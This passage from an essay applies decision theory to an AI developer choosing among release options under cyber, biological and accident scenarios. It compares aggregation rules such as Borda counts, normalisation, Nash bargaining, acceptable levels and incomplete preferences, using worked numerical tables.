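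A scenario weight also differs from an ordinary preference. Inside the cyber scenario, an analyst can describe a choice between a contained outage and a gamble, and the developer can imagine facing it. But no option lets the developer choose between normal service in a world of active criminals and normal service in a world with a hidden fault. New information about threats should often change a scenario weight, even if the developer's preferences between consequences stay the same. If the police arrested most of the groups that attack hospitals, the developer would have reason to give cyber misuse less weight, although it would dislike outages as much as ever.

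A weight thus combines how seriously to take a scenario with how much a point on its scale is worth. In the special case where exactly one of the scenarios must occur and their probabilities $p_s$ are known, the weights for an expected utility calculation are

$$w_s = p_s\,a_s,$$

where $a_s$ is the value of a point in scenario $s$ on the common scale. Suppose a developer gives the cyber and biological columns of the original table equal weight. It may accept the anchors and think biological misuse a fifth as likely as cyber misuse. Or it may think the two equally likely and consider an epidemic no worse than a widespread outage. The weights are the same either way, but most people would want to know which of these the developer believed.

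### Why choices don't separate likelihood from value

We might hope to separate the two factors by watching what the developer chooses. This is a well-known problem even inside one of Savage's small worlds. Savage assumed that the value of a consequence does not vary with the state in which it occurs. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives a short demonstration of how much depends on this. Let $p$ be the probabilities in Savage's representation and $q$ any other probabilities, with none of either equal to zero. Then for every act $f$,

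$$\sum_s p(s)\,u(f(s)) = \sum_s q(s)\left[\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,u(f(s))\right].$$

The left side describes someone with beliefs $p$ who values each consequence the same in every state. The right side describes someone with beliefs $q$ who cares more about what happens in some states than in others. The two sides are equal for each act, so the two people make the same choices. Savage's axioms require the order of consequences to be the same in every state, but multiplying all the utilities in a state by a positive number doesn't change that order.

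Suppose a developer's choices are consistent with assigning a 30% chance to an attack and valuing a dollar the same whether or not one comes. They are equally consistent with assigning a 10% chance and valuing a dollar almost four times as much after an attack as without one.

Baccelli also describes an example from Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1990) that uses two currencies. A pound buys one dollar if some event happens and two dollars if it does not. A gambler paid in dollars has no preference between betting on the event and betting against it, so an analyst who assumes that a dollar has a constant value concludes that the event has a probability of one half. The same gambler considers two pounds if the event happens as good as one pound if it does not, so an analyst who assumes that a pound has a constant value concludes that the probability is one third. The gambler's behaviour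 doesn't show which currency the analyst should treat as constant.

The problem also affects the probabilities inside a scenario. The cyber analysts found probabilities of 40%, 50% and 10% for low, moderate and high skill by comparing bets with the same prize. Suppose the prize was money, and money would be worth twice as much to the developer if the criminals were highly skilled. The bet on high skill would then be more attractive than its probability justified, and the developer's real probabilities would be about 42%, 53% and 5%. The measured probabilities would still add up to 100%, so the analysts' consistency check would not reveal the mistake.

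Describing the prizes more fully helps only if each prize can still occur in every state being compared. If analysts replace "a million dollars" with "a million dollars while customers' networks are failing", the new prize can't occur in a state where the networks are fine, so they can't use it to compare the two states.

### Replies to the problem

The economist Jacques Drèze found that people's choices reveal more about their beliefs when they can influence which state occurs. The probabilities of the states then depend on the option they take, so no single list of multipliers, one for each state, can compensate for wrong probabilities under every option. Many theorists came to believe that this was the only way to recover beliefs from behaviour.

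Baccelli disagrees, because some theories of choice use different probabilities for different options even when the person has no influence over events. For example, a cautious person may hold a set of probability distributions and judge each option by the one least favourable to it. With three states, this person's choices can reveal the entire set if it is built from a finite number of distributions that include three linearly independent ones, meaning that none of the three is a weighted combination of the other two. The argument must also assume that the extra value attached to a state is the same for every option. Baccelli admits that this is a real restriction and that the problem remains unsolvable within ordinary expected utility theory. French's axioms lead to expected utility, so the result does not solve the problem for them.

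*Expected Utility in 3D* (Baccelli, 2021) adds that letting utility depend on the act, and not only on the state, allows infinitely many further representations of the same preferences. Baccelli (2017) argued that any complete solution needs preferences that extend beyond choices. For instance, someone has to say whether a loss would be worse after an attack than before one, even though no available option lets them choose between the two.

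This is a serious difficulty for economists who want to infer beliefs and values from behaviour alone, but less so for a decision analyst, who can ask the developer directly. The developer can say that a billion-dollar loss is equally bad in every scenario, which no pattern of choices could establish. The analyst can then ask separately how likely each scenario is, although both answers may concern circumstances that the developer has never experienced.

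### Whether one decision maker can always compare

According to Stewart and colleagues, unless one option is best on every metacriterion, any decision trades performance on some for performance on others, even if the decision maker would struggle to describe the trade-off. On this view, a developer that refuses to compare an epidemic with an outage will still compare them implicitly when it decides whether to release the system, so it may as well do so openly.

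A developer can choose between options without having an exchange rate between scenarios. In the original table, it could choose trusted access over hold if it counted all points equally, if it counted a biological point as five cyber points and an accident point as two, or if it had no view on the rate and just picked one. This is a reason for caution about any rate that analysts infer from past decisions. If a biological attack would change what the developer wants, it also needs to decide whether to use its present values or its later ones before it can compare anything.

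When scenarios represent stakeholders, a further question is whose comparison to use. French and Argyris (2017), in *Decision Analysis and Political Processes*, argue that a group can put its members' utilities on a common scale only if a "supra-decision-maker" stands above them and applies her own judgement. They acknowledge that John Harsanyi in the 1970s, and more recently Ralph Keeney and Robert Nau, argued that one can construct probabilities and utilities for a group and rank its options by expected utility. French and Argyris reply that such models implicitly assume an agreed exchange rate between people's utilities and also depend on everyone reporting honestly.

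The concern about honesty also applies to the anchors. A biosecurity team that wanted more influence could double the weight of each of its points just by scoring the billion-dollar loss at 95 instead of 90.

French and Argyris extend their view to scenarios, including those built around a future that particular stakeholders want to explore. They regard analyses in different scenarios as impossible to compare on a common scale, and they think decision analysis in a diverse society should clarify disagreements, which political processes then have to settle. They concede that in practice they would run a meeting much as analysts who believe in comparisons between people would.

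Their argument leaves more room for a common scale inside a company. They note that members of an organisation usually share broad aims, and that some groups have a chairperson with the authority to decide. The developer's chief executive could therefore set the exchange rates between cyber misuse, biological misuse and accident, since all three columns are supposed to reflect the developer's own values. She would not have to defend exact figures, and her staff would only have to agree on two limits. With the other answers unchanged, trusted access keeps the highest sum as long as the billion-dollar loss scores above 85 on the biological scale and below about 80 on the accident scale.

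She could also assign a numerical weight to the hopes of open-source programmers relative to those of public-health officials. That weight would be her own judgement about the two groups, and neither would have reason to accept it as a measure of what it stood to lose.

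## Rules that need no common scale

If nobody can set exchange rates between scenarios, the developer can still use a rule whose result doesn't depend on the units in each column. Such a rule has to judge the gap between two scores by something other than points, such as the order of the options, the spread of the scores in the column, a reference outcome or an acceptable level. The Arrow–Sen theorem still applies, so each rule either breaks one of its conditions or uses information that isn't in the table.

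### Counting ranks

The Borda count dates from 1781. In each scenario, it gives an option one point for every other option it beats. With four options, first place earns 3 points and last place earns none.

| Option | Cyber misuse | Biological misuse | Accident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| General API | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Trusted access | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Hold | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

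The Borda count uses only the order within each column, so any change that preserves the order, including squaring every score, leaves the result the same. It also ignores the size of the gaps. Under biological misuse, trusted access scores 15 points above hold and the general API scores 35 above open weights, but each gap counts for one Borda point.

The count also depends on which options are on the list. Without open weights, the other three options tie at 3 points each. Suppose instead that someone adds a second version of trusted access with a slower sign-up process, which scores one point lower in every scenario. Nobody would choose it, but it ranks just below the original in each one, and trusted access now wins with 9 points to the general API's 8. Adding a slightly worse copy of the general API instead would put the general API first, with 9 points to 7 each for trusted access and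 hold. Whoever lists the options can therefore influence the result without changing any scores.

Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, argues that some sensitivity to other options is desirable. He thinks the main reason to want independence is to prevent vote splitting. In his example, based on the 2016 Republican primaries, 40% of voters put Donald Trump first, 35% put John Kasich first and 25% put Marco Rubio first. Trump wins on first places, although 60% of the voters prefer Kasich to him. Maskin shows that a weaker condition is enough to rule out vote splitting. It requires the overall order of two candidates to stay the same only if every voter keeps them in the same order with the same number of other candidates between them.

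The number of candidates a voter ranks between two others is evidence of how strongly the voter prefers one of the two to the other. Suppose a voter's utilities for three candidates are 90, 60 and 10, but we don't know which candidate has which. If the third candidate ranks between the two we are comparing, their utilities must be 90 and 10, a gap of 80. If the third ranks below both, the gap is 30, and if it ranks above both, the gap is 50. Maskin proves that the Borda count is the only continuous rule that meets his weaker condition and a few undemanding ones, such as treating all voters alike.

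His proof assumes a continuum of voters. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extend the result to a finite number of voters by requiring that a small change in voters' preferences not affect the outcome too much. With three scenarios, it is hard to say what a small change would be, because each scenario is a third of the electorate.

The argument from gaps is weaker for the developer than for an election official, because the developer's analysts have measured the gaps with a wheel and don't need to guess them from the ranks. The developer also knows that the slow version of trusted access is nearly the same as the original, so finding that version ranked between trusted access and hold is no evidence of a bigger gap. Maskin avoids using utilities directly partly because voters can exaggerate them, and partly because he doubts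 that attitudes to risk matter when people choose between candidates without uncertainty. His doubt about risk doesn't apply here, since every release option is a gamble, but exaggeration is still a concern if each column comes from a team with a favourite option.

### Majority comparisons

Majority comparison also uses only the order within each column. One option beats another if it scores higher in more scenarios. Each comparison involves only two options, so adding copies of an option can't affect it. However, the developer may not get a ranking. As we saw earlier, the general API beats trusted access, trusted access beats hold, and hold beats the general API, though all three beat open weights.

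A board that compared two options and then put the winner against the third might not notice the cycle. The option that enters last wins. Hold wins if the board starts with the general API and trusted access, the general API wins if it starts with trusted access and hold, and trusted access wins if it starts with hold and the general API. Whoever sets the agenda can therefore pick the result.

All three majorities are two scenarios to one, so a board can't break the cycle by ignoring the narrowest majority, as boards sometimes do. Ignoring the comparison with the smallest lead in points wouldn't be legitimate either, because the leads are in different units.

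### Stretching every column to the same size

Normalisation uses the gaps within a column but discards the units. The most common form, range normalisation, rescales each column so that the worst available option scores 0 and the best scores 1, then adds the scores across each row. Under cyber misuse, hold becomes 0 and the general API becomes 1. Trusted access is 40 points above hold on a range of 60, so it scores 0.667.

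The stretching undoes any earlier rescaling of a column, so no permitted rescaling changes the result. Squaring the values can change it, because squaring alters the relative sizes of the gaps between them.

Variance normalisation is a similar method. The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. The analysts subtract the column's mean from each score and divide the result by the column's standard deviation, which gives every column the same variance. The table shows the totals under both methods, with and without open weights.

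| Option | Range, all four options | Range, without open weights | Variance, all four options | Variance, without open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 0.500 | – | −2.94 | – |
| General API | 2.038 | 1.333 | 1.25 | −0.51 |
| Trusted access | 2.024 | 1.667 | 1.15 | 0.31 |
| Hold | 1.800 | 1.625 | 0.55 | 0.20 |

The general API narrowly wins under both methods when all four options are ranked. If the developer first removes open weights, an option it would never choose, trusted access wins and the general API comes last.

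The reason is that the list of options sets the exchange rates. Range normalisation treats the gap between the best and worst options as equally important in every scenario. With open weights on the list, 75 biological points count as much as 60 cyber points, so a biological point is worth 0.8 cyber points. Without open weights, the biological scores run only from 40 to 80, and a biological point is worth 1.5 cyber points. That hurts the general API, which is 40 points behind trusted access on biological misuse. (A developer that accepted the two anchors of normal service and a billion-dollar loss would value a biological point at five cyber points, with or without open weights.)

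The same thing can happen in philanthropy. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, imagine a grant-maker who receives three reasonable applications and a fourth proposing to inject rats with randomly selected chemicals. The fourth has no chance of being funded, but it changes how much the differences between the other three count. To prevent this, they normalise using only the undominated options. In the developer's case, trusted access would then win whether or not open weights was on the list.

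This remedy works only for dominated options. Suppose the developer also considers supplying the system only to vaccine makers, which scores 0, 81 and 50. No other option dominates this one, because 81 is the highest biological score. When it is included, range normalisation gives hold 1.943, trusted access 1.753, the general API 1.333 and the vaccine option 1.111. Adding the vaccine option changes the winner from trusted access to hold, even though the vaccine option itself comes last.

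A forum post on the same problem, *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, notes that no normalisation can avoid this kind of dependence unless it lets one party dictate or sometimes selects a dominated option, and that none of them is immune to lying. In the original table, for example, the biosecurity team could make trusted access win under range normalisation by scoring the general API at 38 instead of 40.

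### The argument for equal say

The main defence of normalisation comes from philosophers who study moral uncertainty. Someone who is unsure which moral theory is true has a table much like the developer's, in which each theory scores the options on its own scale. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) propose that two theories should have equal influence on a person's decision if the person is equally confident in them, and ask which normalisation achieves this.

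They reject range normalisation because it favours theories that sort almost every action into two groups. In their example, Sophie has 1% confidence in an absolutist theory that forbids all lying and 99% confidence in a version of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. Range normalisation makes a lie under the first theory as bad as ten billion lives of agony under the second. So Sophie mustn't lie to a murderer at the door to save her family, although she is nearly certain that she should. Likewise, a threat scenario in which every option leads either to full containment or to disaster would have more influence than one with a single terrible option and small differences among the rest.

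One of their arguments for equalising variance is based on voting power. If a theory gets a tiny amount of extra weight in the overall sum, the chance that this reverses the order of two options is proportional to the gap between their scores under that theory, assuming we know nothing about what the other theories recommend. When a reversal happens, the improvement by the theory's own measure is also the gap, so the expected improvement is proportional to the gap squared. Adding up the squared gaps for all pairs of options gives a multiple of the variance, so theories with equal variance gain equally from a little extra weight. If we counted only the chance of a reversal and not the improvement, we would equalise the average gap instead.

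A geometric argument also supports normalising by variance. We can treat a column of scores as a point in space and measure its distance from the nearest column that scores every option the same, and so has no influence. The straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation. Other ways of measuring distance lead to range normalisation or to a method based on distance from the median, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend variance only tentatively. One of their collaborators wrote in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that the search for a principled normalisation had "in a certain sense" failed.

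If scores are normalised over only the options at hand and there are just two, the better one scores 1 and the worse 0 in every scenario, however large the gap. The sum then only counts the scenarios in which each option is better, which returns the developer to majority comparisons and their cycle. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues show that every method of this kind can produce such cycles.

They prefer to normalise each theory once, over all the choices that a person might ever face. A developer would compare the spread of cyber scores with the spread of biological scores across every release decision it might ever have to make. This prevents the cycles and lets a particular decision matter more in one scenario than in another. They concede that this is very hard to do, but reply that they are defining the right choice and not offering a practical procedure. Normalising this way would in effect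 create a common scale by assuming that each scenario matters equally in a typical decision.

One objection to giving theories equal influence, reported by Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, is that we can be unfair to a person but not to a theory, so a theory on which little is at stake should have little influence. The objection also applies to threat scenarios, because scaling the cyber and biological columns to the same size hides how much worse the developer may consider an epidemic than an outage.

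Giving each column equal influence is easier to defend when the columns represent stakeholders, or when there is no fact about how their scales compare. It can also prevent a far-fetched scenario with enormous stakes from determining every decision. But a developer worried about this could reduce that scenario's weight directly, and would then have to specify by how much.

### Gains over a reference outcome

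A different way to remove the units is to multiply instead of adding. In 1950 John Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem*, modelled two people, equally skilled at bargaining, who know each other's preferences and can both gain from a deal. In his solution, they maximise the product of their gains over what each would have if they failed to agree. For a developer with three scenarios, the product is

$$(A_{\text{cyber}} - r_{\text{cyber}})\,(A_{\text{bio}} - r_{\text{bio}})\,(A_{\text{accident}} - r_{\text{accident}}),$$

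where $r_s$ is the score of a reference outcome in scenario $s$. An option that falls below the reference in any scenario is ruled out.

Doubling a column doubles the product for every option, so the order stays the same. Adding a constant to a column also leaves the order unchanged if the reference moves by the same amount. Analysts must therefore describe the reference as an outcome, not just a number. The ranking then stays the same under every permitted rescaling, but squaring a column's values can change it.

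If each reference is the worst consequence on its list, all three references are 0. Trusted access ranks first with 70 × 80 × 45 = 252,000, ahead of the general API (216,000), hold (175,500) and open weights (6,000). If the accident reference is instead a better outcome with a score of 40, open weights is ruled out. Trusted access is then only 5 points above that reference, so its product falls to 70 × 80 × 5 = 28,000. The general API falls to 72,000, and hold ranks first with 97,500.

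The product still compares scenarios, but in percentages instead of points. Increasing the gain in one scenario by 20% always offsets dividing the gain in another by 1.2. With the accident reference at 40, raising the accident score of trusted access from 45 to 46 increases its product by 20%, as much as raising its cyber score from 70 to 84. One accident point is worth 14 cyber points for this option only because the accident reference is 40.

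In a negotiation, the reference is what each side would get by walking away. Neither side will accept less than that, and a side with little to gain from a deal is in a strong position. Scenarios aren't parties to a negotiation, so their reference needs a different justification. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, who apply Nash's method to moral uncertainty, find the same difficulty with moral theories and don't think any one reference is clearly right. Their suggestions include the worst available option by each theory's standards, a lottery over which theory's preferred option to take, and doing nothing.

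| Reference outcome | Scores | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Worst consequence on each list | 0, 0, 0 | Trusted access wins |
| The same, with a better accident outcome | 0, 0, 40 | Hold wins |
| Worst available option in each scenario | 30, 5, 20 | General API wins (84,000, against 75,000 for trusted access) |
| Worst undominated option in each scenario | 30, 40, 45 | Every product is zero |
| Equal chance of each scenario's favourite option | 63.3, 61.7, 65 | Every option is ruled out |
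| Hold | 30, 65, 90 | Every option except hold is ruled out |

The developer therefore needs a reason for its reference that doesn't depend on which option it favours. It could use the outcome in each scenario if it kept selling last year's system instead of releasing the new one, or a standard of protection it has already promised its customers. The worst consequence on the list is a poor choice, because it depends on which consequences the analysts thought of. If the accident team adds a catastrophe that no option could cause and makes it the new reference, every option's accident gain grows, and the percentage differences between them shrink.

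The general model also allows lotteries between options, which can do better than any single option. With all references at 0, a 70% chance of trusted access and a 30% chance of hold has expected scores of 58, 75.5 and 58.5 and a product of about 256,000, more than trusted access alone. But few boards would want to decide a release by lottery, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise the same objection in the case of a donor torn between helping the poor and helping animals. Under the product rule, splitting the budget is no better than tossing a suitably weighted coin to decide which cause gets all of it, but people who want to split the budget are not usually just as happy to toss a coin.

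They also show that bargaining can give different answers depending on whether we treat two decisions separately or together. Suppose a developer faces two unrelated yes-or-no decisions and has only two scenarios, cyber misuse and accidents. Saying yes to the first decision gains 19 cyber points and loses one accident point, while saying yes to the second gains 19 accident points and loses one cyber point. If we treat the decisions separately and use the worst score in each scenario as the reference, yes and no both have a product of zero, and the best lottery between them is a fair coin toss. If we treat the decisions together, saying yes to both wins easily. A sum with fixed, roughly equal weights favours saying yes to both either way. Partly for this reason, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of adding up normalised scores.

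*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) starts from different axioms. Nash's solution ignores options that nobody would choose, as long as the reference stays the same. Critics had objected that someone who could have hoped for more might reasonably hold out for more. Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain it could have hoped for, and makes that fraction as large as possible.

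With only a few options, there is rarely one with equal fractions, so we can choose the option whose smallest fraction is largest. With references of 0, the general API and trusted access tie, because each gets half of the possible gain in its worst scenario (40 out of 80 and 45 out of 90). Hold gets only a third under cyber misuse. If the accident reference is 40, the general API wins with 40%, although Nash's product favours hold. The rescalings that leave the choice under Nash's product unchanged also leave this method's choice unchanged, but options that the developer rejects can affect it. For example, the earlier public-health option (10, 95 and 10) would raise the best biological score to 95. With references of 0, the general API's smallest fraction would then drop to 42%, and trusted access would win.

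### Acceptable levels

The developer could also stop looking for the best option and ask which options are good enough, an approach that the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. It sets an acceptable level in each scenario and rejects any option that falls short of one. (The capability thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks are different, since they concern what a system can do.)

If the levels are 50 for cyber misuse, 60 for biological misuse and 50 for accident, all four options fail. The general API falls 20 points short on biological misuse, trusted access falls 5 points short on accident, and hold falls 20 points short on cyber misuse. Open weights falls short on both biological misuse and accident.

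The test at least shows where each option needs work. Trusted access fails only on accidents, so the developer could keep the vetting but limit what the system may do as an agent, for instance by requiring a person to approve any change to a live network. If the analysts score this version at 65, 78 and 58, it passes.

The redesigned option loses 5 cyber points and 2 biological points and gains 13 accident points. Whether this is a good exchange depends on how the scales compare, and the other rules rank the option differently. If we add it to the original four, it comes first on the range-normalised sum (2.099) and on Nash's product with references of 0 (294,060). But it loses majority comparisons to both the general API and the original trusted access, and it comes third on the Borda count. Rules based on order ignore the size of differences, so they don't reflect that the improvement in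 one scenario is large and the losses in the others are small.

With an acceptable level set for each scenario, the same options pass after any rescaling that preserves the order of scores in a column, as long as the level is rescaled in the same way. However, this rule doesn't distinguish among the options that pass. An option scoring 51, 61 and 51 would pass along with the redesigned one, although it is worse in every scenario, so the developer should remove dominated options first.

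Setting the levels can also involve an unstated comparison between scenarios. If the accident level were 45, the original trusted access option would pass without a redesign. Lowering the biological level to 40 would let the general API pass, and lowering the cyber level to 30 would let the hold option pass. Someone who knows the scores can therefore choose a winner by choosing the levels. Even an honest developer may compare scenarios implicitly, by setting a strict biological level because it thinks an epidemic is worse than an outage.

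A rule that sets a minimum acceptable level for each scenario can avoid comparing harms across scenarios if each level is justified within its own scenario. A contract might require hospital systems to be back online within a day. The biological level might be the outcome expected if attackers had only the tools already available, so that any option meeting it leaves the public no worse off than before. The accident level might come from an insurer's conditions. None of these requires anyone to say how an outage compares with an epidemic. Fixing the levels before anyone scores the options would help, though analysts who already have a favourite may be able to guess its scores and set the levels to suit it.

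Levels that are justified separately may be impossible to meet together. Suppose limiting the system's actions had made it useless to defenders and no other redesign worked. The developer couldn't fall back on holding the system, because hold fails under cyber misuse. It would have to relax one of the levels, and choosing which one requires comparing scenarios. Trusted access is 5 points short, while the general API and hold are each 20 points short. However, trusted access falls short in accident points and hold in cyber points, so hold would be closer to passing if each accident point were worth more than four cyber points.

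The opposite difficulty arises when the levels are lenient. With levels of 30, 40 and 45, the general API, trusted access and hold all pass. A developer might then raise the levels until only one option remains, but the result depends on which levels it raises. Raising the cyber and biological levels by one point each leaves only trusted access, raising the cyber and accident levels leaves only the general API, and raising the biological and accident levels leaves only hold. If the developer has no reason to raise one level before another, the three options remain unranked.

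## Choosing when several options remain unranked

A developer that can't rank the general API, trusted access and hold still has to choose one. If the board waits for a better analysis, it is choosing hold in the meantime, because the system stays unreleased.

Sen argued that people can choose sensibly without a complete ranking. He distinguished a best option, which is at least as good as every alternative, from a maximal option, which has no better alternative. He illustrated this with Buridan's ass, the donkey that starved because it couldn't decide between two haystacks. If the donkey could not rank the haystacks, neither was best, but both were maximal, and eating either would have been better than starving. When the developer makes no comparisons between scenarios, one option is better than another only if it dominates the other, so every undominated option is maximal.

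The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter test in his 1986 book *Hard Choices*. An option is admissible only if it comes first under at least one system of value that the decision maker hasn't ruled out. For the developer, each set of scenario weights is such a system. The general API, trusted access and hold each come first when one scenario has all the weight, so all three are both maximal and admissible.

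### An option that no weights favour

The two tests can give conflicting results. Suppose the engineers propose a reduced-capability API, which would give any customer access to a weaker version of the system.

| Option | Cyber misuse | Biological misuse | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| General API | 90 | 40 | 60 |
| Trusted access | 70 | 80 | 45 |
| Hold | 30 | 65 | 90 |
| Reduced-capability API | 60 | 60 | 61 |
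| Drawing lots among the first three | 63.3 | 61.7 | 65 |

No other option on the developer's list dominates the reduced API. The reduced API beats the general API on biological misuse and accidents, trusted access on accidents, and hold on cyber misuse. But if the developer chose at random among those three options, with an equal chance of each, the expected utility would be higher than the reduced API's in every scenario.

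So no weights make the reduced API best. Under any weights, the weighted sum for drawing lots is the average of the three options' sums, so if that average is higher than the reduced API's sum, at least one of the three must be higher too. Conversely, whenever no weights make an option best, some lottery among the others beats it in every scenario. The reduced API is therefore maximal but not admissible, and rescaling a column can't change either result.

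On these scales, maximin and minimax regret would both choose the reduced API. Its lowest score is 60, while no other option's is above 45, and its largest regret is 30, against 40 for the general API. The cyber scores already include the developer's attitude to risk within that scenario, and they mean that it would rather take equal chances of 90, 70 and 30 than have 60 for certain. So a cautious board can't defend the reduced API by pointing out that drawing lots could leave it holding the system back during a wave of cyberattacks, with a score of only 30. It would need a different reason, such as wanting similar protection in every scenario, and it can't say that 60, 60 and 61 are similar without a common scale.

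Lederman, in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, doubts Levi's test because it can allow an option against each rival separately but forbid it when all the rivals are available. For any one or two of the other three options, for example, some set of weights ranks the reduced API above them. It fails the test only when all three are available, because no single set of weights ranks it above them all. Whether that should disqualify it depends on whether the developer thinks its choice has to express a definite view about how much the scenarios matter.

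### Swaps that end in a loss

Critics of incomplete rankings argue that someone who may choose any maximal option can make a series of permitted choices and end up worse off for certain. Suppose the developer starts with the general API and switches to hold, which it is free to do because the two are unranked. An outside company then offers to run the API for a fee, and the analysts score this version at 88, 38 and 58. This version is better than hold under cyber misuse and worse in the other two scenarios, so the developer may accept. The developer now has an API that is two points worse in every scenario than the one it gave up.

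Philosophers call such a sequence a money pump, because someone could collect a small payment each time the victim repeats it. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) uses them to argue that rational preferences must be complete. The developer doesn't have to make either swap, but the objection is that a theory that permits both permits a pointless loss.

Defenders of incomplete preferences reply that the developer needs only one more rule, which is to refuse any option worse than one it has already passed up. The developer has given up the general API, so it would turn down the outside company's version. It could still return to the general API, or accept a version scoring 88, 45 and 58, which is better than the general API on biological misuse and so isn't worse overall.

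Gustafsson and others who rely on money-pump arguments object to letting past options affect present choices. Suppose a second developer had held its system back from the start. It could accept the outside company's offer while the first developer could not, even though both now have the same options and prospects. This difference looks arbitrary if only the future matters.

The objection is weaker when the developer expects the offer, because it can then compare whole plans at the outset, and "keep the API" dominates "hold, then the inferior API". The developer needs the rule about past options only if the offer is a surprise or if it doesn't trust itself to follow a plan. Consulting the minutes of earlier meetings seems a small burden if it avoids a certain loss, and many people would find it less arbitrary than inventing an exchange rate between outages and epidemics. Lederman lists Gustafsson's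 money pump among the considerations against incomplete preferences but has some sympathy with the philosopher Alex Worsnip's doubts about it.

### Exchange rates implied by a choice

Another argument is the one from Stewart and colleagues that any choice implies a trade-off. To see how much a choice implies, let $c$, $b$ and $a$ be the weights of a cyber, biological and accident point. If the developer chooses trusted access over the general API because trusted access has a weighted sum at least as high, then

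$$70c + 80b + 45a \ge 90c + 40b + 60a,$$

which simplifies to

$$40b \ge 20c + 15a.$$

This limits the rates but leaves most of the question open. If cyber and accident points count equally, a biological point must be worth at least seven-eighths as much as either. Someone who valued it at nine-tenths as much would make the same choice as someone who valued it at five hundred times as much. If trusted access is also chosen over hold, the rates must satisfy $40c + 15b \ge 45a$, which still leaves a wide range of possible rates.

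The developer may also have picked an unranked option without using any weights. That is a fair reply for a single choice but works less well for a series. Suppose that next year the developer considers loosening the rules for another system, which would gain 20 cyber points and 15 accident points but lose 45 biological points. Loosening them implies that $20c + 15a \ge 45b$. Together with the condition from choosing trusted access over the general API, this requires $40b$ to be at least $45b$, which is impossible if all the weights are positive. The two choices are a mistake at any exchange rate, because the developer has lost five biological points and gained nothing compared with choosing the general API and leaving the rules alone.

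### Decisions that are worse together

Such losses can arise even when every decision looks defensible. Suppose a developer is concerned only with cyber and biological misuse. It installs a filter that blocks questions about pathogens but also frustrates many people who defend computer networks. This change gains 2 biological points and loses 10 cyber points. The developer later relaxes its identity checks for customers in a hurry, which gains 4 cyber points and loses 10 biological points.

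| Decision | Cyber misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Install the filter | −10 | +2 |
| Relax the identity checks | +4 | −10 |
| Both | −6 | −8 |

Each change is unranked against doing nothing, but making both is worse than making neither. We call such a pair jointly dominated. The money pump has the same structure. Switching from the general API to hold changes the scores by −60, +25 and +30, and switching from hold to the inferior API changes them by +58, −27 and −32, so the two switches together lower every score by 2.

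Fixed weights would prevent this. If every accepted change must have a weighted sum of at least zero, the total can't be negative in every scenario. A developer that counted a biological point as six cyber points would install the filter and keep the checks, while one that counted a cyber point as three biological points would skip the filter and drop the checks. A developer with equal weights would make neither change. Even badly chosen weights rule out making both changes, as long as they are fixed and positive, so consistent decisions are no evidence that a developer's exchange rates are right.

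The developer can get most of this protection without weights by considering related decisions together or by keeping a running total for each scenario. With running totals, it would refuse any change that left every total worse than some other combination of options it could have chosen. After installing the filter, the developer would therefore refuse to relax the checks. This requires a stable scale within each scenario, so that ten cyber points mean the same in March as in November. It also assumes that the effects add together, which they might not. If the filter has already stopped most people who want help with a pathogen, relaxing the checks may lower the biological score by fewer than 10 points.

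### What inconsistent trade-offs can cost

American spending on safety and health gives some idea of how large the losses might be. *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (1995) reports the net cost per year of life saved for 587 ways to prevent premature deaths in the United States. Tengs, Adams and colleagues took the estimates from published economic analyses and revised them where necessary to make them comparable.

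Tammy Tengs and John Graham used this research in a 1996 chapter, *The Opportunity Costs of Haphazard Social Investments in Life-Saving*. They looked at 185 programmes costing about $21 billion a year and estimated that spending the same money on the most cost-effective ones could prevent about 60,000 more deaths a year, roughly doubling the number prevented.

Tengs gives some examples in a summary for the NCPA, an American think tank. Heart transplants cost about $253 million a year and add about 1,600 years to patients' lives, or $158,000 for each year of life. Controlling radioactive emissions from plants that refine phosphorus costs $2.8 million a year and saves at most one life a decade, or $5.4 million for each year of life. If hospitals could find more donor hearts, spending that $2.8 million on transplants at the same price would add about 18 years of life annually instead of about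 half a year.

This is joint dominance on a large scale. One decision costs $5.4 million per year of life saved, while others leave much cheaper ways of saving life unused, so a different combination could save more years of life for the same money. We can see this without deciding how many dollars a year of life is worth.

But the comparison can mislead if it leaves something out. Heinzerling's *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions*, a critique named after the 1995 study, objects that Tengs and Graham count no benefit of regulation except the human lives they could quantify. If controlling pollution also prevents nonfatal illnesses or protects a river, moving its budget to transplants sacrifices those benefits, and the present combination may not be dominated. Heinzerling also argues that the research depends on controversial moral judgements about whose lives are worth saving, and that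 Graham encouraged people to misread the data as proof that federal regulations commit "statistical murder".

The example supports checking an AI developer's decisions against one another, but it doesn't show how much the developer would gain. Many separate agencies, hospitals and legislators produced the American pattern, whereas one board can review all of a developer's release decisions. The American figures also use dollars and years of life, which are the same units in every programme. A developer's analysts may draw up a new list of consequences for each system, and then points from one decision can't be added to points from the next, even within one scenario. The developer's scores may also omit things it cares about, such as access for outside researchers, just as Tengs and Graham's figures omitted rivers.

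### A bonus in a sealed envelope

Uncertainty makes it even harder to choose between unranked options. Caspar Hare's *Take the Sugar* (2010) describes one puzzle, later called "opaque sweetening", in which one option comes with a bonus but the chooser can't see which prize that option contains.

Suppose a coin toss decides which of two sealed envelopes gets a contract to sell the general API and which gets a contract to hold. The developer must take one envelope and carry out its contract. The right-hand envelope also contains a grant worth one point in every scenario.

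| Coin | Left envelope | Right envelope |
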